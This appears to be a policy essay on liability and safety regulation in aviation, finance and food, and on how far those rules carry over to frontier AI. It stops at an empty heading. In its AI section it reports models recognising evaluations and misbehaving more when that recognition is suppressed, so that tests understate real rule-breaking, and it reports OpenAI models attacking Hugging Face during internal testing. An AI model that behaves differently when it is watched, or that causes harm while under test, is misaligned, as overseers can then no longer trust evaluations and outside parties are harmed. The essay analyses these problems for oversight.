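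Three crews faced this emergency. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the others to use the switches. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had needed the switches. The next day's crew kept countering MCAS without cutting the power. The Ethiopian crew did cut it, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. They apparently restored the power about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

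One crew did save the aircraft, so the pilots had some real control. But Boeing had made 346 lives depend on pilots quickly diagnosing a system that most of them had never heard of.

### What the official inquiries concluded

The FAA invited NASA and nine foreign or international aviation authorities to help review its approval of the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for updating an old design, which requires a manufacturer to reassess only the parts it changes and those the changes affect. The rule works for isolated changes, but it did not adequately address the combined effect of many changes or their effect on the crew. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, warned that complying with every regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety". He wanted manufacturers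 to remove hazards through design where possible and rely less on pilots.

The reviewers also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). They thought it had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft (Insurance Journal (2019)). A regulator's power to make the final decision is of limited use if it lacks the staff to question what the manufacturer tells it.

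The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, were harsher, accusing Boeing of concealing crucial information and describing the FAA as captured by the industry it regulates. Boeing and the FAA replied that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that the aircraft was compliant and took its two crashes as proof that the regulations were inadequate. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse Boeing, which knew things about MCAS that the people who wrote the regulations could not have known.

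Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, a sensor miscalibrated by a repair shop, gaps in the airline's maintenance records, and the crew's handling of the emergency. If any of several people had done a better job, the aircraft might have landed safely. Boeing still looks like the cheapest cost avoider, because the aircraft already had a second sensor and the software only had to compare the two readings. Changing the software would also have protected every airline at once, including those with worse mechanics or less experienced pilots.

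### What has changed since 2020

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and leaves pilots enough control to override it. Pilots must also train in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had worked hard to avoid.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. Before delegating a decision about a critical design feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave. It must also approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with these employees' work. The act kept delegation because manufacturers still have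 the expertise.

Changing how those employees are treated has been harder. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against them. The act would also have barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern system for ranking and explaining alerts, but in 2022 Congress exempted the remaining versions of the 737 MAX in return for other safety improvements.

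In January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of its factory workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, then raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A few weeks before raising it, the FAA had let Boeing resume final safety approvals for some new aircraft, alternating with FAA inspectors. The accident suggests that a regulator should check a manufacturer's factories as well as its paperwork, but it is weak evidence about the 2020 act, which was mostly about design.

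Criminal law has done little to hold individuals accountable. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5bn, mostly to airlines and victims' families, to settle a charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA. Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot, was the only person to stand trial, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request.

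### Investigating without assigning blame

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Other bodies assign blame or liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains these rules. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where it was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may take part. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) joined the investigations in Indonesia and Ethiopia under this rule.

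The investigator should also be separate from the regulator. The NTSB told the Senate that it does not write operating standards or certify equipment. It therefore had no approval of its own to defend when it criticised the FAA's guidance on pilots' reactions. Its report on that guidance did not analyse the two crews' actions, so the NTSB could examine why the design depended on a particular reaction without first deciding whether the pilots were at fault. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would" (Flight Safety Foundation).

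American law reinforces the separation by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, though claimants can use much of the factual evidence it collects. England is less strict, and in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014) the Court of Appeal let a claimant rely on an official accident report.

Most useful warnings come from flights on which nobody was hurt. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood when they could descend, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

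Partly because of that crash, NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, mechanics and controllers send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The FAA will generally not fine or suspend someone who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction, nobody notices, and a suspension would cost her $10,000. If the FAA has a 2% chance of finding out, staying silent has an expected cost of $200, while reporting the mistake without protection would cost her the full $10,000. With the FAA's promise, reporting costs her nothing and removes the $200 expected cost, so she has a reason to reveal a mistake that could kill passengers if another crew made it.

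Denmark's experience suggests that people respond to such promises. In 2001, the country gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 in the year before to more than 900 in the first year. Mistakes surely did not increase that much, so controllers must previously have left nearly all problems unreported. More reports do not prove that flying became safer, however, and voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong.

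One objection is that this protects careless people. If two pilots make the same mistake, only the one who fills in a form escapes the penalty. Bereaved families may also resent that the people who know most about a crash speak to investigators whose conclusions the families can't use in court.

The protection is limited to penalties from the regulator. It doesn't cover claims for damages, and prosecutors and claimants can gather their own evidence. EU law also withholds protection from anyone who acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. But that boundary is vague, and a mechanic who isn't sure whether she is protected may decide to say nothing. Protecting individuals is much easier to defend than protecting a company. If one of the Boeing employees who knew about the ten-second test had reported it confidentially, the FAA could have protected that employee and still acted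 against Boeing.

Separating accident investigation from blame doesn't make it impartial. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and its investigators attributed the airline's 2019 crash to MCAS in their final report. The NTSB, from Boeing's home country, agreed about MCAS but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But because both countries took part, each could publicly challenge the other's account.

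### Who pays after a crash

Early aviation lawmakers worried about people on the ground. Britain's Air Navigation Act 1920 made aircraft owners liable for damage on the ground without proof of negligence, and roughly twenty American states later adopted similar rules. Someone whose house was hit by a plane had gained nothing from the flight and could not have avoided the damage. As flying became safer and more familiar, most of those states returned to negligence, but Britain kept its strict rule. Strict liability can thus be a temporary measure for a technology whose dangers nobody yet understands well, although Britain's experience shows that aviation can also mature under it.

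For international flights, the Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that the airline was at fault, so passengers did not have to prove it, but usually limited compensation to about $8,300. The limit protected a young industry from ruinous claims by reducing what the families of passengers who died could recover.

The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced that limit with two tiers. Since December 2024, the boundary between them has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or roughly $200,000. If a passenger's death causes a loss of $1m, the airline owes the first $200,000 even when it took every possible care. It owes the other $800,000 unless it can prove that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. In either tier, it can pay less if the passenger's negligence contributed to the harm.

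This arrangement gives families some money without a dispute about fault. For any further compensation, it puts the burden of proof on the airline, which has the maintenance logs and training records. The tenant in the electricity case, by contrast, must prove carelessness from records that other companies hold. The convention also requires airlines to carry insurance and lets them seek repayment from others, such as the manufacturer if a design defect caused the accident.

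The convention does not govern passengers' claims against manufacturers, and it did not cover most of the Lion Air passengers because their journeys were domestic. After the Ethiopian crash, many families sued Boeing in Chicago. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for their losses and the families gave up claims for punitive damages, which left only the amounts of compensation in dispute. In November 2025, in the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a jury awarded one victim's family more than $28m.

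### The time limit on suits over small aircraft

Makers of small aircraft once faced claims over designs that were decades old. American shipments of small aircraft fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits. Recessions and a glut of used aircraft probably contributed too. In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally bars suits against the manufacturer once an aircraft is 18 years old. The act covers aircraft with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled passenger service. People on the ground can still sue, as can anyone hurt because the manufacturer hid a known danger from the FAA. Each new part has its own 18-year period.

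Production recovered. Cessna resumed making small piston-engined aircraft, which it had stopped doing in 1986, and American shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000. The economy was also growing, so the recovery was not due to the act alone.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, examined how safety changed as individual aircraft turned 18 and their manufacturers stopped being liable. Accidents became less common, although they should have become more common if liability had been keeping these aircraft safe. Owners and pilots took more precautions, apparently because they could no longer count on the manufacturer to pay. This fits Shavell's example of the man with the power mower.

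The result applies to people who have a lot of control over their own safety, such as private pilots, who choose the weather they fly in, their route and their mechanic. The passengers on the two 737 MAX flights had almost no such control. The study also compared older aircraft with slightly younger ones, so it does not show whether manufacturers would design new aircraft less carefully if they were never liable.

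## Finance: responsibility for bought-in models and fraud losses

When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, its regulators hold it responsible for what the model does, much as if it had built the model itself. The bank usually has no regulator's approval of the model to rely on, unlike an airline buying a new airliner, whose design a regulator has approved.

### Checking a model that someone else built

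The Federal Reserve and another bank regulator issued SR 11-7 in 2011. It was the main American guidance for banks on managing model risk until April 2026, when three regulators replaced it with the shorter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Under both versions of the guidance, a bank should validate its models. A bank that buys a model to estimate how likely loan applicants are to default should examine the design, including whether the vendor used data on borrowers like the bank's own. It should also compare the model's predictions with actual defaults, and keep doing so as its customers and the economy change. To provide what the guidance calls "effective challenge", the people who check the model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a bad model changed.

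Vendors often treat their code and data as trade secrets. SR 11-7 advised banks without access to them to rely more on testing how the model's output changed with its inputs, and on comparing the model with others. Under the new guidance, a bank that does not receive the code, data or method should still understand the model's design, development data and performance. The guidance places no duty on the vendor to explain them.

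A bank can learn a lot about a bought-in model from its results, without seeing its code. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank would expect 200 defaults. If 260 borrowers defaulted, the bank would have good evidence that the model was wrong, provided that borrowers default independently, because chance would then rarely move the total by more than about 30. But defaults take months or years to appear, and a recession could produce the same excess. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so it may not notice if the model overestimated their risk.

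Full access to a model doesn't guarantee a good check either. In January 2012 JPMorgan's reviewers approved a new in-house model that roughly halved the reported risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives. One of its spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, so it underestimated volatility. The bank lost more than $6bn on the portfolio that year. An internal inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers were pressured to hurry.

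The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30bn in assets, and says that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", leaving banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. These models are among the hardest for a buyer to check. KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them.

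Britain uses contracts to get information out of suppliers. According to Reed and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority's rules require a firm that outsources important work to have the supplier promise to disclose developments that could seriously affect that work, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. Because the regulator specifies these promises, buyers depend less on knowing what to ask for. But Reed and colleagues expect suppliers of agentic AI to resist promises about performance, because they can't predict what their agents will do.

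### Suppliers that many banks share

A bank can switch suppliers or keep a backup, but it can do little about its competitors' dependence on the same cloud company. In October 2025 a cloud outage disrupted many financial firms at once, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026).

Britain now supervises some of these suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered cloud and technology businesses owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can demand information from these companies and make rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The companies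 must assess themselves every year and rehearse their response to disruptions.

All four are on the list for reasons other than training AI models, although Google and Microsoft sell AI through their clouds. Reed and colleagues expect the main developers to become candidates for designation once British finance depends on their models. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that oversight is limited to the resilience of the services and that financial firms remain responsible for managing their suppliers. The regulators could therefore ask a designated developer how quickly it would recover from an outage, but if its model wrongly refused loans to thousands of people, the banks that used it would be responsible.

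Shared models can also cause harm that no single bank would notice. In *The Mills Review* (2026), the FCA considers what happens if many lenders use similar models and all withdraw from the same group of customers. A self-employed plumber whom one lender wrongly refuses can normally try another, but that doesn't help if the other lenders use the same model. Each bank would see only its own refusals. A regulator could see the pattern if it knew which firms used which model, but the review warns that regulators may have limited information about this.

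### Making a named person answer

Holding a bank responsible doesn't settle who inside it should act. Since 2016 Britain's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to assign responsibility for each important area to a named executive, whom the regulators approve. Each executive has a written statement of their responsibilities. Britain later extended the regime to insurers and most other financial firms.

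If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the executive for not taking the steps to prevent it that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. This is more forgiving than the American food law under which courts have convicted executives who did not know of a violation, because executives who took reasonable steps are not liable, and the regulator has to prove that they did not take them. Parliament first passed a version that put the burden of proof on executives, but dropped it before it took effect. Moving the burden to the regulator matters more when the evidence is hard to interpret, as it often will be with an AI system.

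A failed computer migration at the bank TSB shows what reasonable steps can mean for a bought-in system. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new platform that a sister company, SABIS, had built with the help of many subcontractors. The platform failed, and up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65m in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. The PRA said he had not made sure that TSB properly reassessed SABIS's ability to do the job or obtained good enough assurance that it was ready.

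There is little evidence on whether the regime prevents harm. In a PRA evaluation in 2020, a large majority of the senior managers surveyed said it had improved behaviour, but they were describing their own industry to their regulator. Regulators have penalised few people for failing to take reasonable steps, which could mean that managers now take more care or that enforcement is weak. There is no control group because the rules took effect at all the large banks at the same time. The regime also imposes a burden, which the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* aims to halve while keeping individual accountability.

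The Mills Review, which Sheldon Mills led for the FCA's board, examines how the regime would cope with AI at five levels of autonomy. It finds that the regime works well at the first three, where a person uses AI as a tool, works alongside it, or takes its advice and then decides. Oversight is harder at the fourth level, where the AI prepares an action and a person approves it. At the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while a person watches. Someone is still accountable, but they may struggle to show that they had meaningful control.

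Suppose an agent makes 100,000 transfers a day, moving customers' savings between accounts to get them better interest rates. The responsible executive could not review them all, even with a large staff. Effective steps would come before the transfers or apply to all of them at once. They could include a cap on how much the agent may move, tests on past data, an alarm for unusual patterns, and a way to stop the agent. Reed and colleagues similarly conclude that a firm must restrict what an agent is technically able to do, not just have a policy of reviewing its decisions. The Mills Review also suggests that better tools for testing systems before and after release could help senior managers take reasonable steps.

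Firms told the review that they would adopt autonomous AI more confidently if the FCA explained which steps it considers reasonable. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies and a publication on good and poor practice. However, Reed and colleagues observe that after a failure, a firm that followed a regulator's guidance often only has to correct the problem for the future. If the FCA published a list of steps that later proved inadequate, executives who had followed it would have a good excuse.

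The Mills Review makes a stronger argument for personal accountability. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business. An executive would find it harder to accept the risk of losing her career, and the firm cannot easily compensate her for that loss.

### Chip cards

Finance also has rules that move a loss to a party that could have prevented it. Before October 2015, the bank that issued an American payment card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a copy of it in a shop. A chip makes a card much harder to copy, but it only protects against copies if the shop's terminal can read it. The shop had to pay for the terminal, while the bank got most of the benefit.

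The card networks then changed their rules. If the genuine card had a chip but the shop had no chip terminal, the shop's side paid for the fraud. If the shop had the terminal but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank paid. The precaution worked only if both adopted it, so the loss fell on whichever had not, and nobody had to estimate which of them could prevent fraud more cheaply in a particular case.

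According to the Federal Reserve, fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.68bn in 2015 to $2.91bn in 2016. Over the same year, remote card fraud, mostly online and by telephone, rose from $3.40bn to $4.57bn, so the total increased. Online shopping was growing anyway, but criminals who could no longer use copied cards in shops could also switch to websites, where customers type in a card number and the chip gives no protection.

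### Scam refunds in Britain

In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the payment herself, for example because a caller claims to be from her bank's fraud department. Many British banks used to refund some victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to refund most victims up to £85,000 for transfers within the UK. The victim's bank refunds her and then collects half of the refund from the firm that received the money.

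Charging the receiving firm was the larger change. Criminals need accounts to collect the money, and only the firm that holds the account can see that a student who normally spends £200 a week has received £40,000 from strangers. Previously, that firm had little to lose from the fraud. The consultancy Frontier Economics, whose evaluation the PSR published in July 2026, found that firms had since strengthened their monitoring of incoming payments, mainly to detect accounts used by criminals.

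Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) compared April to December 2023 with the nine months after the rule began. The value of comparable scams fell by 21%, or about £73m a year. Losses per £1m sent fell from £181 to £116. The share of all APP fraud losses that victims got back, including losses from scams outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back £316m, or 88% of the money, on claims covered by the rule in its first eighteen months.

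The rule may not have caused the whole decline. Losses in the first half of 2024, before it started, were already 18% lower than a year earlier, according to the PSR's *APP scams performance report* (2026). Frontier suggests that firms may have acted early because they knew the rule was coming, which is plausible but hard to separate from other causes. Its best evidence is that the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which had the strongest reasons to improve, improved the most. But firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, even without a change in the law. The interviews provide some evidence that the rule had an effect, since one firm called it "the main driver behind the investment".

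Fraud may also have moved elsewhere, as it did with chip cards. Losses from scams that sent money abroad, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39m a year. Any such shift would reduce the policy's net benefit, which the PSR reports as £17m to £29m a year. That figure is the £73m minus the extra £44m to £56m a year that Frontier estimates firms spent on prevention and administration. If the whole £39m had moved from domestic scams because of the rule, the policy would instead have had a net cost of £10m to £22m a year. That assumption is too pessimistic, and the calculation leaves out the distress that victims avoid, but it is less certain that the policy saved money overall than that it got victims refunded.

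### Whether refunds make customers careless

Critics predicted that customers who expected a refund would stop checking whom they were paying. The same worry arises in Shavell's example of the man with the power mower. To guard against this, the British rule lets a firm deduct up to £100 from each refund and refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable.

Firms have rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. But the rejection rate is a poor measure of caution because it also depends on how firms apply the standard. Frontier found that one firm rejected more than a quarter of its cases on this ground, while others rejected none.

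The number of scams is more informative. Scam payments fell by 12%, from 39,600 a month to 34,700, and they would probably have risen if customers had generally become much less careful. They did rise again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly because of low-value scams such as goods that never arrive. Customers may have become a little less careful with small purchases, or criminals may have turned to payments too small to trigger the banks' new checks. Either explanation fits the data. The fear that refunds make customers careless seems exaggerated for large payments, because a refund takes effort to obtain and few people would knowingly risk their savings on the chance of getting one.

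### Singapore's order of payment

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began on 16 December 2024, covers a narrower type of fraud, in which a victim enters her banking details on a fake website and a criminal uses them to make payments she never approved. Under the framework, a bank must, for instance, delay risky transactions for twelve hours after someone activates a new security token, send alerts in real time, and let customers block their accounts at any hour. A telecoms firm must filter out text messages that contain known malicious links.

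The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in any relevant duty. If it did not, the telecoms firm pays if it failed in one of its own. If both did everything on their lists, the customer bears the loss. The British and Singaporean rules cover different scams, but applying both to the same £8,000 loss shows how they differ:

| What went wrong | British rule | Singaporean rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer's bank failed to send an alert | Each bank pays £4,000 | The customer's bank pays £8,000 |
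| The telecoms firm failed to block a malicious text | Each bank pays £4,000 | The telecoms firm pays £8,000 |
| Every firm met its duties | Each bank pays £4,000 | The customer loses £8,000 |

Like any fixed share of a loss, the British split can leave each bank with too little reason to act. A receiving bank that could prevent £10,000 of losses by spending £6,000 on checks would save only £5,000 in refunds. In Singapore, a bank that omits a listed check bears the full loss, so it has good reason to spend the money. But it has little financial reason to adopt a check that is not on the list, even a cheap and effective one, because someone else bears the loss once the bank has met its duties. Under the British split, a bank saves half of the losses that any effective check prevents, whether or not the check is on a list, and nobody has to keep a list up to date.

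Singapore's rule covers telecoms firms, but Britain's does not. The PSR wants technology and telecoms companies to do far more against scams, and plans to publish data on the platforms that fraudsters use. Banks can stop a payment and social networks can remove the advertisement that started the scam, but a rule that leaves out the networks gives them no financial incentive to remove it.

Reported scam losses in Singapore were about S$1.1bn in 2024 and about S$456m in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than in the same period of 2024. The fall is weak evidence of the framework's effect, because victims made the transfers themselves in roughly four-fifths of the cases reported in 2024, and the framework doesn't cover such cases. In July 2025 the police gained the power to restrict the accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed.

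### Lenders who sold their loans

Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of American mortgage lending shifted losses away from the firms best able to prevent them. A lender that meets a borrower can check whether her job is secure and her stated income is believable, and it gains from checking if it keeps the loan. Many lenders instead sold their loans to firms that bundled thousands together and sold investors shares in the payments, a process called securitisation. The investors bore most of the loss from a bad loan but had never met the borrower. Lenders often promised to buy back loans they had misdescribed, but such a promise was worth little once a lender had gone bankrupt, as New Century did.

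In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010) tested whether selling loans made lenders careless. Among loans with little documentation, they compared those to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 and those to borrowers just below, because the market treated 620 as a threshold. Loans just above it were easier to sell, although a borrower with 621 is almost the same as one with 619. Simply comparing sold loans with unsold ones would not have worked, because lenders might have chosen to sell the bad ones.

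Among loans in securitised pools, borrowers just above the 620 cutoff defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it. If lenders had screened everyone equally, the borrowers above the cutoff should have defaulted very slightly less often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers below 620 more carefully because the lenders were more likely to have to keep those loans.

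Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, proposed another explanation. A lender might find that an extra check costing $300 saves it $310 on average for a borrower with a credit score of 619, but only $290 for one at 621. Even if it kept every loan, it would check only the first borrower, so defaults would jump at 620 without any securitisation. They argued that lenders had taken the threshold from the underwriting guidelines of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage buyers. In their data, defaults jumped at 620 even in groups of loans where the chance of being sold did not jump at that score.

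Keys and colleagues replied that the relevant market was the one for poorly documented subprime loans, where sales did become easier and faster at 620. The dispute is partly about which data describe that market properly, and evidence from the cutoff alone probably can't settle it. Other evidence supports the original finding. Purnanandam (2011) found that banks that had been selling many of their mortgages when the market froze in 2007 were left holding loans that performed worse than those of other banks.

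In 2010 Congress responded by requiring firms that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, and regulators completed the rules in 2014. The EU has a similar requirement. The effect depends on which 5% the firm keeps. Suppose a $300 check would prevent $2,000 of expected losses on a loan. A firm that keeps 5% of every loss saves only $100 by checking, so it won't check unless its share is at least 15%. But if the firm must absorb the first losses on the whole pool of loans, up to 5% of the pool's value, it saves the full $2,000 as long as losses stay below that level. American rules allow either method.

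The risk-retention rules also exempt most ordinary home loans. Regulators first proposed limiting the exemption to loans with a 20% down payment, among other conditions, but dropped that requirement after lenders and housing groups objected that it would shut out many buyers. The duty to keep some of the risk usually falls on the firm that assembles the pool of loans, so the lender who interviewed the borrower may still keep none. Furfine (2020) found that commercial mortgage lending, where the rule applies more widely, became more cautious after it took effect, with smaller loans relative to property values.

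Having a stake in the outcome only helps against risks that people take seriously. Lehman Brothers kept tens of billions of dollars of property and mortgage assets because its managers expected to make money on them, and it went bankrupt in 2008.

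## Which of these rules suit frontier AI

A rule from one industry suits another only if the facts that make it work are also true there. Juice producers can make juice safe because they know which bacteria to kill and what temperature kills them. Nobody knows of a similar treatment for a language model. But other rules, such as making a named banker responsible for a system the bank bought, depend on far fewer such facts.

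### The case for borrowing

Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. In all four industries, governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must prove they stay within that limit. American nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that limit, 100 reactors would average one such accident a century.

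AI developers were setting their own limits and choosing their own tests when Behrens and Özcan reviewed their policies in October 2024. Anthropic promised to stop developing any model that could help a science student create a dangerous pathogen, but OpenAI made no such promise. Both companies have since rewritten their policies, and newer laws mostly still let developers choose their own thresholds.

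The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) found that none of the British sectors it examined, including food, transport and energy, treats voluntary standards as sufficient. In *New rules?* (2024), written for the same institute, Smakman and Davies list five features that make AI hard to regulate: complexity, unpredictability, change over time, opacity and uncertain benefits. They argue that none is unique to AI. Opacity, for example, also occurs in medicine, where doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

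Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want AI developers to document their safety work throughout training, as the makers of aviation software must. They expect this to protect the public and help careful developers defend themselves in court. They note that some people would apply other industries' controls to AI with only minor changes, while others would add continuous monitoring after release. Kierans and colleagues prefer to match each tool to the kind of harm it handles best. This is sensible, but it requires knowing what each tool depends on.

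### Six premises

The argument for borrowing has six premises, which food, aviation and finance meet to different degrees:

| Premise | Food | Aviation | Finance | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can list the hazards in advance | Mostly | Mostly, though Boeing misjudged MCAS | For one model, yes; for a whole market, less so | Only the gravest ones, or those of one particular use |
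| Someone can measure safety at a known step | Yes, for example by temperature | Yes, before approval | Slowly, as loans default | Poorly |
| Each step has an owner | Yes, but nobody inspects the home cook | Yes | Yes, though lenders once sold off the risk | Yes for hosted models, no for copied weights |
| Knowledge can pass along the chain | Yes, apart from fraud | Yes for faults in service; it failed for MCAS | Partly, because of trade secrets | Partly, and some of it does not exist yet |
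| A regulator can check | Yes | Yes, but it relies on manufacturers' staff | Yes, though complex models are hard | Only with the developer's cooperation or new legal powers |
| Accidents are small enough to learn from | Yes | Yes | Usually, but not in 2008 | So far |

A failed premise rules out only the rules that depend on it.

### Hazards that nobody can list completely

A slaughterhouse can list its hazards because cattle carry a limited number of dangerous microbes and people use all beef in much the same way. But people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after its release. The developer in the electricity case may not have imagined that its model would disconnect a flat. Kierans and colleagues point out that training can also give a model abilities nobody intended, such as helping with cyberattacks.

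AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) adds that most AI risks involve an adversary. Bacteria in food do not deliberately evade safety controls. AI risk also changes unusually fast, takes many forms and falls largely on people outside the company. The article finds no other single field with all four traits, and describes nuclear power as a poor model because its technology changes slowly. It recommends borrowing from a different field for each trait, such as cybersecurity for adversaries.

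These differences make a complete list impossible, but a partial one is still useful. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A deployer can list what might go wrong in its own service. The harms most likely to be missing from both lists are serious but not catastrophic, and occur in uses that neither the agencies nor the deployer thought of.

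### Tests that stop measuring

Unlike meat thermometers, tests of AI models become less useful as the models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated its cybersecurity tests, meaning that it did too well for the tests to track further progress. A saturated test of a dangerous skill shows that the model has the skill, but not how much more dangerous it is than the previous model.

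Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

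If a model breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, but identifies 80% of tests as tests and never breaks the rule in those, the tests will show a rate of 0.2%. Running more tests will make that estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 1%.

Even without this problem, testing cannot establish very low risks. After *n* independent tests with no failures, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs three million tests without a failure. According to Behrens and Özcan, the FAA wants critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers show this by calculating from the failure rates of parts and backups, rather than by flying a billion hours. Three independent systems that each fail once in 1,000 hours will all fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. An AI developer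 has no comparable list of parts, and if it uses a second copy of the model to check the first, the two are likely to make the same mistakes.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, considered limits on risk itself, such as a maximum increase in the likelihood that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. They found such limits more principled than limits on what a model can do, but harder to evaluate. They therefore recommended using risk limits mainly to help set capability limits. This is a reasonable compromise, though estimating how much damage a capability is likely to cause is still largely guesswork. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

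### Harm before release

Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) compares AI developers to drug companies, arguing that developers may experiment freely in the laboratory but should have to show that a model is safe before releasing it widely. The comparison fails because an AI model, unlike an experimental drug in a laboratory freezer, can cause harm outside the laboratory while it is still being tested. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, so a check just before release would have come too late.

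When a company uses its own model internally, there is no separate deployer or user, so it is easy to identify who is responsible. Deciding when to check the model is much harder. Kierans and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to help build the next ones. Although Lorica (2026) is generally wary of new regulation, in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* he thinks testing models before internal use is more practical than banning self-improving AI, which nobody has defined clearly. But he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model had met them.

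### Copies, secrets and accidents

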